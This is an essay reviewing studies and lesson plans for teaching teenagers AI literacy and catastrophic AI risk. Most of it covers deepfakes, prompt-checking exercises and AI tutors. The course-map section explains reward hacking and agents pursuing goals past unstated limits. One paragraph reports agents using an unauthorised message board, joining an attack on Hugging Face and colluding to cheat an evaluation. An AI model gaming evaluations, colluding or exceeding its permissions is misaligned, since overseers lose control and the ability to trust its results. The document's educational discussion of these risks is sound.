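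The researchers analysed 205 questionnaires from before the workshop and 163 from after it. Before the workshop, 82.4% of students said they had seen a deepfake, 18.5% had shared one and 7.3%, or about 15 students, had created one. The questionnaire's definition covered both a harmless joke about a friend and a fake nude. Half of the students knew how to report a deepfake, but only 34.1% felt confident they would know what to do if they were the subject of one, and 6.8% said this had already happened to them. These answers show why lessons on deepfakes might be useful, but Bergh and colleagues report them only for the first questionnaire, so they can't show whether these lessons changed anything.

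After the workshop, students rated themselves higher on most questions about knowledge and skill. The researchers measured the size of the differences with *r*, which is not in units of standard deviations. An *r* of 0.1 usually counts as small, 0.3 as medium and 0.5 as large.

| What students rated | Difference after the workshop (*r*) |
|---|---|
| Knowledge about AI | 0.445 |
| Understanding of how AI is trained | 0.399 |
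| Understanding of AI's bias and errors | 0.302 |
| Confidence in using AI tools | 0.279 |
| Privacy skills on social media | 0.245 |
| Interest in a career in AI | 0.189 |

The largest figure means that if one student were picked at random from before the workshop and another from after it, the second would claim more knowledge about three times in four, counting ties as half. Students' expectations of AI's effect on society barely changed.

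One set of questions came closer to a test. Students ticked which everyday tools use AI, and the share who ticked Netflix rose from 38.5% to 65.6%, while the share for Spotify rose from 60.5% to 76.7%. The figures for calculators and microwaves hardly changed, so students were not just ticking everything by the end of the day.

There was no comparison group, so the changes may not be due to learning. Students had just spent the day in workshops about AI, and programme staff collected the forms, so students could easily guess which answers would please the staff. At one school, 35 students did not return the second questionnaire, and they may have been the least interested. Because the forms were anonymous, the researchers couldn't match each student's first and second answers or remove the missing students' answers from the first set.

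About 107 of the 163 students ticked Netflix afterwards. Even if all 42 students missing from the second set of forms had left it blank, the share would be 52%, well above the original 38.5%. The same calculation for Spotify gives 61%, almost exactly its original share. The students probably learned something about Netflix's recommendations, but the Spotify result could in principle come entirely from which students filled in the second form.

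Bergh and colleagues asked students to rate how well they understood that AI can be biased or wrong, but did not test whether they could find a mistake in an answer. Students may have formed a habit of checking that day, but this study could not have detected it. The researchers acknowledge that they relied on self-reports and measured only the immediate effect. Two of the five authors work for Day of AI Australia, whose ethics committee approved the research. The charity has previously received money from Microsoft and Google's charitable arm, though neither funded this study.

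### Question the Machine: what students did

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues observed students at work. They ran a two-hour workshop in a French middle school for students aged 13 to 15. It began with an explanation of how language models generate text, why their answers can be incomplete or wrong, and why even fluent answers deserve scrutiny. The class then discussed common problems with chatbots' answers. Finally, small groups received a goal and a first prompt (the request typed to the chatbot). They predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked a follow-up question. The exercises did not use the science problems that came later.

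Two days later, students had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. Each problem came with one suggested prompt and was on paper, so that students couldn't paste it into the chatbot. Three of the suggested prompts left out information the chatbot needed and were likely to produce vague or incomplete answers. The researchers didn't tell the students this. For each problem, students used the suggested prompt or wrote another, judged whether the chatbot's answer was correct, asked a follow-up question if they wanted to, and wrote a final answer in their own words. The researchers counted using a prompt with missing information as accepting a flawed prompt.

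The final sample had 76 students who had attended the workshop and 40 from other classes who had not. Those who had attended accepted 51.5% of the flawed prompts, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the other group. Their judgements of the chatbot's answers also followed the quality of the prompt more closely. Their final scores averaged 11.38 out of 20, compared with 10.29, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. That is a modest gain for two hours' teaching, and both groups still did fairly badly even though they could use a chatbot.

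Did the workshop teach students to tell good prompts from bad ones, or just to distrust whatever they were given? Clerc and colleagues calculated a score for this,

*d*′ = *z*(share of good prompts accepted) − *z*(share of flawed prompts accepted),

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A student who can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart scores 0. The average was 0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without it, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence that students became more active is stronger than the evidence that they became more discerning.

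Students need more than suspicion. Those who had not taken the workshop scored about four points lower out of 20 on problems where they threw out a good prompt and wrote their own than on problems where they used it. Workshop students could rewrite a good prompt without scoring lower, perhaps because they knew which details to keep.

Before the science session, students had also filled in questionnaires about their attitude to AI, their trust in it, how well they knew its limits and how they monitored their own thinking. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01 for the questions about AI and 0.04 for those about thinking, where 1 is a perfect correlation). A student can report more confidence because she has learned some new vocabulary or wants to be polite. Rejecting a flawed prompt is much closer to what a teacher wants her to do at home, because she has to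 notice that something is missing and take the trouble to rewrite it.

Measures of behaviour can also mislead. The workshop had encouraged students to revise prompts, so some may have rewritten the later ones because they thought the researchers expected it. Clerc and colleagues also point out that students normally write their own prompts, so testing whether they accept a suggested one is artificial. The researchers did not read the conversations, so they know that students asked follow-up questions but not whether the questions were good.

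The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. School timetables decided which classes had the workshop, and nobody measured students' ability in science beforehand. Another 27 students attended the workshop but missed the science session. The statistical analysis treats the students as independent, although whole classes were in one group or the other, so it probably makes the results look more certain than they are. The difference in follow-up questions is large enough that it might well hold up in a stricter analysis, but the difference in final scores might not. The study covered one school and one subject, and Clerc and colleagues say that it does not show lasting learning.

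This gives some support to the argument that habits outlast particular errors. The flaw was a missing detail in a sensible-looking request, which is less obvious than a misspelled country, and students applied what they had practised to a different subject. But two days is a short test of whether a habit lasts. The study also did not cover spotting sycophancy, deciding not to use AI, or checking facts against outside sources, which is the main part of Charleston's advice. Even the skill the workshop taught may become less useful. Most students used GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, and a better chatbot may notice that a prompt is incomplete and ask for the missing detail.

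In *How AI Literacy Changes Student Use of AI*, AI for Education, Charleston's trainer, calls the study "an initial proof point" for short training courses, while acknowledging that the study is small and the gains modest. That description is fair, though the organisation has an interest in the result. The French students learned by revising prompts and questioning answers in small groups, so the study is better evidence for that kind of practice than for a demonstration in an auditorium.

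### Showing mistakes without the practice

An Estonian experiment was more like the map demonstration, and its result was discouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 students in their last year of school to read one of two texts online. One text briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. Students averaged just over four minutes on the longer text.

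They then tried eight mathematical puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution. Four solutions were right and four were wrong. Students could accept the solution or reject it and choose an answer themselves. Some of the mistakes were easy to see. In one puzzle, four people were 3, 8, 12 and 14 years old in some order, but at one point ChatGPT's working gave one person's age as 6. Twenty-one of the 36 students accepted its answer.

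The longer text did not clearly reduce how often students accepted wrong solutions, but it did make them reject more of the right ones (37%, compared with 19%). These students still reported learning more than the other group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, so a survey of their opinions alone would have made the text look successful.

The table shows these results alongside the French ones. The "advice" was a solution in Estonia and a suggested prompt in France, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact figures.

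| Group | Good advice accepted | Flawed advice accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia, short introduction | 80.9% | 55.9% | 25.0 |
| Estonia, text with mistakes | 63.2% | 48.7% | 14.5 |
| France, no workshop | 79.2% | 66.7% | 12.5 |
| France, workshop | 74.4% | 51.5% | 22.9 |

The gap was narrower among students who read about mistakes in Estonia and wider among those who practised in France, but neither study was large enough to be conclusive. Puppart and Aru doubt that their text simply made students trust ChatGPT less, because students should then have accepted fewer wrong solutions too. They did accept slightly fewer, though with only 36 students that could have been chance, so a general loss of trust remains a plausible explanation.

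The French students also had two hours of practice rather than four minutes of reading, and they could ask another question when they doubted an answer. Estonian students who doubted a screenshot could only try to solve the puzzle themselves. This is a reason for teachers who use the map demonstration to follow it immediately by giving students an answer to check and an atlas to check it in.

### Planting mistakes on purpose

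Teachers can add mistakes to a chatbot's output instead of waiting for it to make them. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review about students who program with AI, recommends repeated practice with output that is correct, obviously wrong, subtly wrong, or right for the wrong reason. Students also need an independent way to find out which is which. In a history class, a teacher could change a date in three of six paragraphs written by a chatbot and hand out all six with a textbook. Counting both the errors students catch and the correct statements they wrongly reject would show whether their judgement had improved. The exercise would work just as well with next year's chatbots. It takes time to prepare and run, though in a Carnegie Mellon University module a chatbot does part of the teaching.

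Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, planted errors automatically. In their workshops, 115 children aged 8 to 18 built and tested their own chatbots. A separate AI model graded each child's instructions to the chatbot for clarity, precision and consistency. If any grade was low, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be fluent but false. The researchers call this "controlled hallucination", and nothing on the screen revealed it. Children using the full version could have a second model check a reply or compare two models' answers side by side. They could also adjust how confident the chatbot sounded, while a separate bar showed how confident the model was in its answer. This teaches children that a confident tone doesn't prove an answer is correct, which should still apply when a chatbot makes no spelling mistakes.

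Children may still trust a chatbot after finding errors in its answers. Some of the students aged 10 to 13 deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that they worked as their makers intended. Older students more often linked trust to openness about the limits of the chatbot's information. A teacher of the younger group might first have to explain that a chatbot can work as designed and still give false answers.

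The automated method could also lead children to conclude wrongly that clear instructions make a chatbot truthful, because the false replies stopped once a child's instructions were good enough. Real chatbots can hallucinate even when the question is clear, so some of the planted errors should appear in reply to clear instructions too.

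## Lessons on catastrophic AI risk for teenagers

Students cannot look up the odds that people will lose control of advanced AI, as they could a date in a chatbot's answer, because nobody knows the odds and experts disagree widely about them. Ready-made lessons on catastrophic AI risk take very different approaches. One course builds up to the subject over thirteen modules on how AI works, while a separate lesson starts with a newspaper article about human extinction.

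### A course that builds up to loss of control

Stefan Bauschard, who writes a newsletter about teaching and AI, designed the longer course for high school teachers. DebateUS's *Teaching AI*, a map of the course last updated in August 2026, puts the modules in a fixed order because each depends on the ones before it.

| Modules | Question | Some of the ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | What is the machine? | Systems that find rules in examples |
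| 3–4 | How does it predict? | Next-word prediction, training data, scale |
| 5–7 | How did it become capable? | Training on people's preferences, reward hacking |
| 8–9 | How does it act? | Agents, hidden instructions, unstated limits |
| 10–11 | Does AI need a new kind of model? | Robots, whether text alone can carry meaning |
| 12–13 | What if AI matches or surpasses people? | Timelines, self-improvement, control |

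The argument about loss of control starts in module 5, which covers training on people's preferences. Developers use those preferences to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, then use that model's scores to train the chatbot. The chatbot learns to score well, which is not quite the same as being helpful. Finding a way to score well that misses the point is called reward hacking. In modules 8 and 9, students consider what happens when developers give a model tools and let it act repeatedly without a person checking each step. Such a system, called an agent, may pursue its goal past limits that nobody thought to state. In failures of this kind, according to the map, "Nothing malfunctioned." Module 13 is about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Students ask whether a system could improve itself to that level and whether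 anyone could then correct or stop it.

This sequence teaches the difference between having human-like motives and pursuing a goal, which the Experience AI safety unit leaves out. A system can do harm without human-like motives if its training rewards the wrong thing and it can act on what it has learned.

One calculation in the course needs care. The map describes a step that is 95% reliable as fine once and "near-certain failure across two hundred". The probability of getting all 200 steps right is

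0.95²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000035,

or about 1 in 28,500. This assumes that every mistake is fatal and that the agent never notices one. If it caught and repaired 49 of every 50 mistakes, the probability of success would be 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A student who learned only the first calculation might conclude that AI cannot finish long tasks, when current agents often do.

The course includes sceptical views. In module 11, students use two packets of evidence to debate whether a system can learn meaning from language alone. A take-home task replaces the test. Module 12 compares four definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can handle new tasks in many fields without being rebuilt for each. Students learn five questions to ask about anyone's prediction, and the module deliberately gives no forecasts. The map warns that people with something to sell use the term "AGI"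 loosely. Module 13 promises "the full range of serious positions" on superintelligence and a note for teachers on students' anxiety.

However, the map doesn't name those positions, and it lists slides and activities but no readings. DebateUS marked only modules 1 and 5 as complete in August, with the core of the others built. The order is also a problem, because a class that runs out of time will learn how AI works but skip superintelligence, the subject on which students most need to hear several sides.

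### A lesson that starts with the news

*Lesson Plan* (2025), by the Norwegian teacher Ann Michaelsen, is about existential risk, meaning a risk that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Students first read a Guardian article about experts who want AI companies to calculate the risk of their systems escaping human control. The experts want the companies to follow the example of the scientists who, before the first nuclear test in 1945, calculated the odds that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

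Students mark the article's ethical dilemmas, its historical analogies and the language that creates urgency or doubt. They discuss whether the nuclear comparison is fair, whether anyone can measure the risk, what international agreements could do, how to balance caution with innovation, and how the media shape people's fears. Each student then writes an essay, with at least one counterargument, on one of two questions. One is whether the law should make companies calculate and publish the existential risks of their systems. The other is whether fear of AI escaping control is justified or a barrier to innovation.

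The discussion of measurement could be the best part of the lesson. The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed a "Compton constant", the probability that an advanced AI escapes human control, named after a physicist who considered the danger of the 1945 test. A class could see how such a number depends on judgement by breaking a similar one into steps:

P(disaster) = P(someone builds the system) × P(people lose control, if built) × P(disaster, if they lose control).

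A student who puts each of the three steps at 50% gets 12.5% overall, while one who puts each at 80% gets 51%. Their results differ by a factor of four, though they disagree only moderately about each step. The physicists of 1945 could at least work from the known physics of nuclear reactions. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how advanced AI will behave, so a precise figure may look more scientific than it is.

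Michaelsen wants the extra readings to offer diverse perspectives, but their range is narrow. One is another account of the call for companies to assess the threat. Another is a LinkedIn summary of Tegmark's work and of the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research. The third is a general website of AI news and research. For the second essay question, students have to cover opinions ranging from Tegmark's to those of AI sceptics, but no assigned article is by a sceptic, so they have to find one themselves. A teacher could easily fix this by adding one good article that argues the danger is remote.

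### Debate and role-play

Both plans use discussion because a teacher can't simply give students the right answer. In a formal debate, the teacher assigns sides, gives each side evidence and has students answer the other side's points. Students who argue a view they don't hold have to learn the best reasons for it, especially if the teacher makes them swap sides halfway through. The weakness is that a debate has two sides and a winner. People who doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe may think that advanced AI is far off, that developers will be able to control it, or that talk of extinction distracts from harms happening now. A debate between "AI is dangerous" and "AI is safe" would lump these different claims together.

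Role-play can include more positions than a debate. One student might act as the head of an AI company that has found a fault before a launch, another as a rival who will launch anyway, and others as a regulator and a worried customer. They have to agree on what to do. The exercise teaches how competition can push people into risks that none of them wants, which a debate about the odds of disaster can easily leave out. It can also teach caricatures if the student playing the executive knows nothing about executives beyond a stereotype of greed.

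The best recent evidence on these formats comes from a course on AI ethics, not catastrophe. *A Human-Centered Approach to Ethical AI Education in Underresourced Secondary Schools* (Kuskova, Howell and colleagues, 2026) describes a college-credit course offered in 12 American high schools, each serving many students from low-income families. Nearly 180 students completed it. Each week they watched about an hour of recorded video, had lessons with a teacher at their school, and joined an online discussion led by an undergraduate. They debated policies, role-played decisions about governing AI, and wrote about cases in hiring, healthcare and surveillance. For each case they had to say under what conditions they would allow the system, what harm it might do and which safeguards they would add.

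Afterwards, 122 students, about two-thirds, completed a survey. Their ratings averaged 4.65 out of 5 on questions about whether they had applied what they learned and thought critically about several viewpoints, 4.37 for confidence with college-level work, and 4.79 for feeling comfortable in the course. When asked how meaningful the course was for students, the eight schoolteachers who responded gave an average of 4.88, while the 12 undergraduates who responded gave 3.92. The undergraduates' lower rating deserves attention because they graded the students' work and led their discussions, though with so few respondents the gap could be due to chance.

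These ratings show that students liked the course and felt challenged by it, but not that their judgement improved, because nobody tested it before the course and there was no comparison group. Kuskova and colleagues, who developed the course they were evaluating, acknowledge the reliance on self-reports and the lack of earlier measurements. They still overstate their results when they write that the study provides evidence that courses can develop ethical judgement. They may already have had the material for a better test, because students defined responsible AI at the start and returned to their definitions at the end. Independent markers could have scored both versions without knowing which came first.

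### The case for teaching it

Bauschard argues in *Recurrent Depth* (2026) that schools teach students how to use AI when they should teach them to govern it. His main example is an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Around 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and agents worked together on ways to cheat an evaluation. These events were far from catastrophic, but they give teachers a real case of AI systems doing what their makers did not intend. Until recently, teachers had to rely mostly on thought experiments and laboratory tests.

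Another reason to teach the subject is that young people will live longest with the results of today's decisions. How much a lesson helps them depends on when advanced AI arrives. If it arrives within two or three years, most 14-year-olds will not have voted. If it takes 30 years, they could learn about it as adults, from better evidence. The argument is strongest for students close to voting age and for arrival dates between these two, when students will be voting or working while the important decisions are still open.

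Headlines also reach children whether or not schools discuss them. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes a mother who was walking home from her children's elementary school when she saw posts in which AI insiders warned of human extinction. Teenagers use the same social media, often without an adult to ask. *Let's have open and intelligent conversations with our children about AI* (Bernard and McNall, 2026), an opinion article, calls on parents and schools to talk to children about AI. According to its summary, the aim is to make children feel at ease with AI. Conversation is a good idea, but a teacher who sets out to reassure or alarm children has already decided how worried they should be.

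Headlines about an AI apocalypse might lead schools to pause and review the technology more carefully, according to the summary of the Education Week article *Headlines Warn of an AI Apocalypse. How Should Schools Respond?* (Klein, 2026). AccuTrain's newsletter item about the article, *How Should Schools Respond to Alarms of an AI Apocalypse?* (2026), highlights the question of whether fear of AI will add to the pushback against too much technology in schools. Students who have read that AI may kill them still need an answer, whatever their school decides about its software.

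One possible answer is that people have always panicked about new technology. *Beyond the Panic* (Baule, 2026) advises school leaders to put the alarm about AI in historical context, starting with Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful. The history is useful for the worries Baule lists first, such as cheating and the decline of students' thinking. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because people can only look back on extinction warnings that turned out to be false. Students would learn more by asking what each warning was based on than by counting how many were wrong.

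### Does it crowd out present harms?

Parents who object to AI in schools mostly worry about more immediate dangers than catastrophe. Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*, reports sweeping AI bans in the two largest American school districts and complaints from parents that schools are experimenting on children with unproven technology. According to *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say* (Klein, 2026), parents also worry about data privacy, videos and screen time. A school with three hours for AI risk could reasonably spend all of them on chatbots' mistakes, fake nudes and companion apps, because students already face those problems and can act on them immediately.

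Lessons on chatbot flattery and on catastrophic risk overlap. Bauschard's students learn how training on people's preferences can teach a chatbot to seek approval, which explains where sycophancy comes from and is also one step in the argument about loss of control. A teacher could explain flattery first and catastrophe later with little extra effort. The last modules still need their own class time, which for younger students is probably better spent on deepfakes. Catastrophic risk fits more easily into a class of older students who already discuss nuclear weapons or climate policy.

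### Teaching or recruiting?

Many people who teach about catastrophic AI risk believe the danger is urgent and too few people are working on it, so they may want students to join them. One organiser of an extracurricular course for 15- and 16-year-olds posted a draft list of topics online and said it should encourage students to go into AI safety research. One reader objected that the list contained many beliefs for students to adopt and hardly any skills, and another thought it represented a single pessimistic school of thought. The organiser promised more caveats and more mention of experts who disagree.

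Caveats help, but a lesson can include many of them and still lead students to only one conclusion. A better test of balance is to ask students for the strongest case against their own view, then show it to someone who holds the opposing view. If that person finds the case weak, the course has probably been one-sided.

Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), a project that began in 2016, went into schools to teach the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Its full programme included a part on threats to humanity's survival, but it was not a course on AI risk. SHIC is still a useful precedent for advocates teaching about AI risk in schools, because many people in AI safety have links to effective altruism.

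SHIC ran 106 workshops in 2018 for 2,580 participants at 40 institutions, most of them high schools around Vancouver, according to Bullock and Low's *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*. Just over half of the students had one session of about 80 minutes, in which they compared several charities and chose one to receive a donation. The others usually had three sessions, including one on careers. A quarter of the schools that SHIC contacted booked a workshop, more than it expected, and teachers often asked for another. Surveys before and after the workshops showed small improvements in knowledge, attitudes and values on most questions, though students may have given the answers they thought the instructors wanted.

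SHIC cared most about whether students stayed involved, so it invited interested ones to advanced workshops.

| Stage | Students |
|---|---|
| Eligible to hear about advanced workshops | 1,396 |
| Received an invitation | 508 |
| Expressed interest | 17 |
| Attended in November | 5 |
| Attended in December | 2 |

Both students who came in December had also come in November. Only 37 of 388 students started a survey three months after the workshops. Bullock and Low suspect that students were busy, that email was the wrong way to reach them, and that students had been less interested than the surveys suggested. SHIC suspended the workshops in 2019, partly because it would be harder to convince donors who wanted lasting involvement and because its parent charity had more promising uses for the staff.

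Whether this was a failure depends on the purpose. A teacher would be satisfied if a student understood an argument about charity, disagreed with it and never thought about joining anything, but SHIC would have counted her as lost. The same conflict of interest can arise when an AI safety group offers a lesson, even if it sells nothing. If its funders count recruits, the group has a reason to make the danger sound more certain and the careers more attractive than the evidence supports. Schools can ask a visiting group how it measures success.

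They can also ask whether it will tell students who it is. In most cases SHIC did not use the term "effective altruism" in its programme. Its team later said it had not wanted teachers and parents to think it was recruiting young people into a movement, and had wanted to protect SHIC and the movement from each other's bad publicity. One reader of Bullock and Low's report called the omission "mildly dishonest". Leaving out the term also made it harder for students to look up criticism of the movement.

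In 2021, the community health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, asked anyone planning a programme for high school students to let it know, because work with them carries risks that are absent or smaller with adults. The team offered advice and contact with other organisers, but wrote that these risks did not normally justify delaying a project, making it smaller or changing it significantly. The Centre thought such outreach promising, and its mild warning is no substitute for a school's own rules on visitors and contact with students outside class.

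### Fear, and what students can do with it

There seems to be no study of whether lessons on catastrophic AI risk make teenagers more or less anxious. SHIC's experience of teaching about threats to human survival in general offers limited evidence. Of the 20 teachers who answered its survey, one thought parts of the programme were unnecessarily distressing. At another school, two teachers found the part on existential risk too alarmist for students of about 14, although none of the students seemed upset. SHIC's staff found that many students thought human extinction was much more likely than specialists did, so the lesson may have reassured them. However, this is an adult's impression of how the students felt. Teachers also can't reassure a class about AI in the same way, because experts disagree so much about the risk.

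Research on climate change gives more reason for concern. In 2021, Caroline Hickman of the University of Bath and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. More than 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and people who thought governments were responding badly tended to be more distressed. The survey didn't separate the effect of lessons from that of news or floods, but it suggests that a teacher who explains a danger should also explain who is working on it and what has been tried.

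A school could fairly easily test how lessons on AI risk affect students' anxiety. It could randomly assign classes to have the lessons this term or next, and give all of them a short anxiety questionnaire before this term's lessons, just after them and a month later. The school should also ask whether students feel they can do anything about the risk. The comparison should be with students who have seen the headlines but had no lesson, since few teenagers will have heard nothing about AI risk.

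A student who takes the danger seriously may reasonably ask what to do next. She can write to a politician, learn more or consider a career in the field, but these steps all seem small compared with the danger. In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, Jurkovic (2026) proposes a more drastic step, an indefinite school strike outside a government building to demand an end to the race to superintelligence. He advises students to talk to their parents first and to consider the harm to their education, because advanced AI might take longer than he expects. If the adults who persuaded her to strike were wrong, that harm would fall on the student and not on them. A teacher shouldn't recommend the strike, but could ask an older class how likely disaster would have to be, and how much one student's protest would have to change, for it to be worth missing a year of school.

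## AI tutors that teach about AI: a school module and Lens Academy

An AI tutor usually talks to one student at a time, often with no adult reading along, whereas a teacher who asks a class whether a school strike is worth it can see how the students take the question. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere have tried a school module on writing prompts in which an AI system marks the students' work. Lens Academy, a nonprofit, uses an AI tutor in a free online course on superintelligence that anyone can join.

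### Practising with a chatbot and an AI grader

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, tried the module in 11 secondary classrooms. They wanted students to know what a chatbot can do for their learning, when to use one, and how to word a request so that the reply helps them learn. Students answer two warm-up questions, with hints, and then work through three made-up situations: they have just learned what a cell is in biology and want to know more, they have a geography quiz the next day, and they are stuck on a maths assignment due the next day.

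Each situation has the same four steps. The student reads what she is supposed to know already, what she wants to achieve and what materials she has. She writes a prompt, reads the chatbot's reply and clicks "Check my prompt". An AI grader then passes or fails the prompt on several criteria and explains each verdict. She can rewrite the prompt or move on. The system ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

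Every prompt has to be relevant and concise, have a clear purpose, and give some background, such as the student's level or her reason for asking. Geography and maths prompts should also ask for an explanation, but maths prompts should not ask for the solution, because the student is meant to do her homework herself with the chatbot's help.

The grader marks only the student's request. Students don't have to judge whether the chatbot's reply is true, whereas the French students who practised questioning a chatbot had to judge both the prompts and the answers. Teachers did tell the class that the grader could make mistakes.

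### How well the AI's marks matched people's

Two researchers marked 483 prompts by hand, and the AI grader gave the same verdict 92% of the time on average. That figure is hard to interpret alone because on some criteria nearly all students passed or nearly all failed, so a program that always gave the more common verdict would also have scored well. The last column of the table estimates that program's score from the researchers' marks.

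| Criterion | Students who passed | AI grader's accuracy | Accuracy of one verdict for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 90% | 98% | 90% |
| Clear purpose | 71% | 85% | 71% |
| Concise | 95% | 93% | 95% |
| Gives background | 9% | 96% | 91% |
| Asks for explanation | 56% | 90% | 56% |
| Doesn't ask for the solution | 64% | 88% | 64% |

The grader did slightly worse on conciseness than a program that passed every student. It was much more useful on the last two criteria, where students' results varied most. But on one of these, whether a prompt asked for an explanation, the grader's reasons were often poor and scored only 0.72 out of 1.

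One student added "Answer in Sanskrit" to a prompt about the water cycle, and the grader wrongly marked the prompt as irrelevant. It sometimes failed prompts as too long because they contained background, which another criterion requires. In maths, it passed a request for the steps to solve two particular equations because the student had not asked for the values of *x* and *y*, even though the steps would end with those values. It also failed a general question about how to solve such equations, which is what a stuck student ought to ask.

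An accuracy of 88% is tolerable for a practice exercise, but the maths errors concern the line between getting help and cheating. A student could learn from them to get the answer past the grader by using the phrase "list the steps", which is reward hacking by a human.

### Students gained more confidence than skill

The evidence on learning comes from six of the 11 classrooms, all in East Asia, where 111 students used the module in June 2024. In the first situation, 4% of students gave any background in their prompt, and in the third 11% did. Xiao and colleagues treat this as a real improvement (*p* = 0.039, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time). But they compared four criteria and the other three showed no clear change. If nothing had improved, the probability of at least one such result in four independent comparisons would be

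1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19,

or nearly one in five. Even if the improvement is real, about nine in ten students still left out the background after two rounds of feedback on exactly that point.

On a short multiple-choice test, 98 students averaged 4.4 out of 6 before and after. Xiao and colleagues think the test was too easy to show progress. They are partly right, but an average of 4.4 still left some room for improvement. They also noticed that students could recognise a good prompt without being able to write one. So for the other classrooms they replaced the test with ten true-or-false and five open questions. Three of the open questions and three of the true-or-false ones were about the right difficulty and separated stronger students from weaker ones, which none of the original six had done. These results are useful to anyone writing such a test, but the second round did not evaluate the teaching.

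The clearest increase was in agreement with the statement "I know how to use AI to help me learn", which rose by about 10%. The paper describes this as a more positive perception of using AI for learning, but the statement measures students' opinion of their own know-how. A student could agree strongly and still think that AI is bad for schools.

The rise in confidence looks more like a warning than a success when considered alongside the students' prompts. Students felt readier to use AI, but most of them still wrote prompts that failed the module's own standard and had not practised checking a reply. The Estonian students who read about ChatGPT's mistakes also felt that they had learned more than their choices showed. Still, building confidence was one of the designers' aims, and a student who has discovered that a chatbot can write her practice questions has a better option than asking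 it for answers. One student wrote that if AI gave her the answers "I won't learn anything", which suggests that the lesson did more than promote AI.

The module treats a chatbot as the right tool in all three situations. The designers had considered unsuitable uses of AI, since the multiple-choice test included some, and they could add a fourth situation in which the best move is to close the chatbot and ask a teacher. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare the module with any other way of teaching, so nobody knows how much the chatbot and the grader contributed. They could compare it with a printed list of the criteria and some examples.

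### A unit at Lens Academy

Lens Academy teaches about misaligned superintelligence, meaning superintelligence whose goals conflict with what people want. Its founder, Luc Brinkman, is an engineer who came to AI safety in the summer of 2025 and says he is not an expert in it. He works with people who have spent five years or more in the field. In a post looking for a co-founder, Lens Academy describes the course as "Not a survey of all possible AI risks" and says it covers the part most likely to cause human extinction.

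*Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, Lens Academy's announcement of a course that began in June 2026, lists software engineers, researchers, policy professionals and students among earlier participants. The course is not a school programme, but it requires no application and the announcements state no age limit, so a 15-year-old could presumably sign up. She would then join a private online group with adults she has never met. A school that wanted to recommend the course would have to consider this before the syllabus.

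The introductory course takes six weeks, at about five hours a week. A participant describes its units in *Reflections on Lens Academy*:

1. Students read a chapter of the set book. If a term or an argument puzzles them, they can ask the AI tutor about it.
2. Without looking back, they spend a few minutes writing down everything they remember. Psychologists call this retrieval practice, and it generally fixes material in memory better than rereading does.
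3. They write what struck them, what confused them, which claims they doubted and which assumptions they noticed.
4. They answer questions, many of which ask them to explain or evaluate an argument in their own words.
5. The tutor comments on the answers, pointing out where the reasoning is strong and which assumptions are open to challenge. AI also marks tests against a written set of criteria.
6. They discuss the week's material in a small group led by a volunteer, whom Lens Academy calls a navigator.

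Students also have a partner who checks each week that they have done the reading. The participant found that they read more carefully when they expected to reconstruct an argument later, and liked being able to look things up without leaving the page. They already believed AI safety was important, and say the course mainly changed how they thought people should learn about it.

The order of the steps is sensible because students commit to something they remember and something they doubt before they see the tutor's comments, so the tutor can't supply either. However, Brinkman notes that copyright has kept the book off the platform. If the tutor doesn't have the text either, it has to answer questions about a chapter from what the model learned in training, and may hallucinate the details. Students can check its answers against the book, which is at least an easier check than most.

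### Ten dollars a student

Lens Academy aims to spend less than $10 on each additional student, or less than about 33 cents an hour over 30 hours of study. Software handles sign-ups, timetables and attendance records, the tutor gives individual attention, and the navigators are unpaid. If Lens Academy paid navigators $20 an hour, a weekly 90-minute meeting for six students would cost $30 per student over six weeks. The target excludes the founder's salary and the cost of building the platform, though these costs shrink per student as enrolment grows.

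The first trial, or alpha, had 20 students and lasted seven weeks in early 2026. The June course followed, and in August Lens Academy's *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* advertised an advanced course alongside the introductory one, by then called AI Risk Fundamentals. In September, Brinkman wrote in a note added to an older post that the founding team was complete.

None of this is evidence of learning, and no controlled test of the Lens Academy course seems to exist. Lens Academy has published favourable remarks from students, such as "Interactive and thought-provoking", but apparently no test scores or dropout figures. It also doesn't appear to have named the model behind its tutor. Brinkman uses Claude Code, an Anthropic programming tool, for most of his own work, but the tutor could use a different model.

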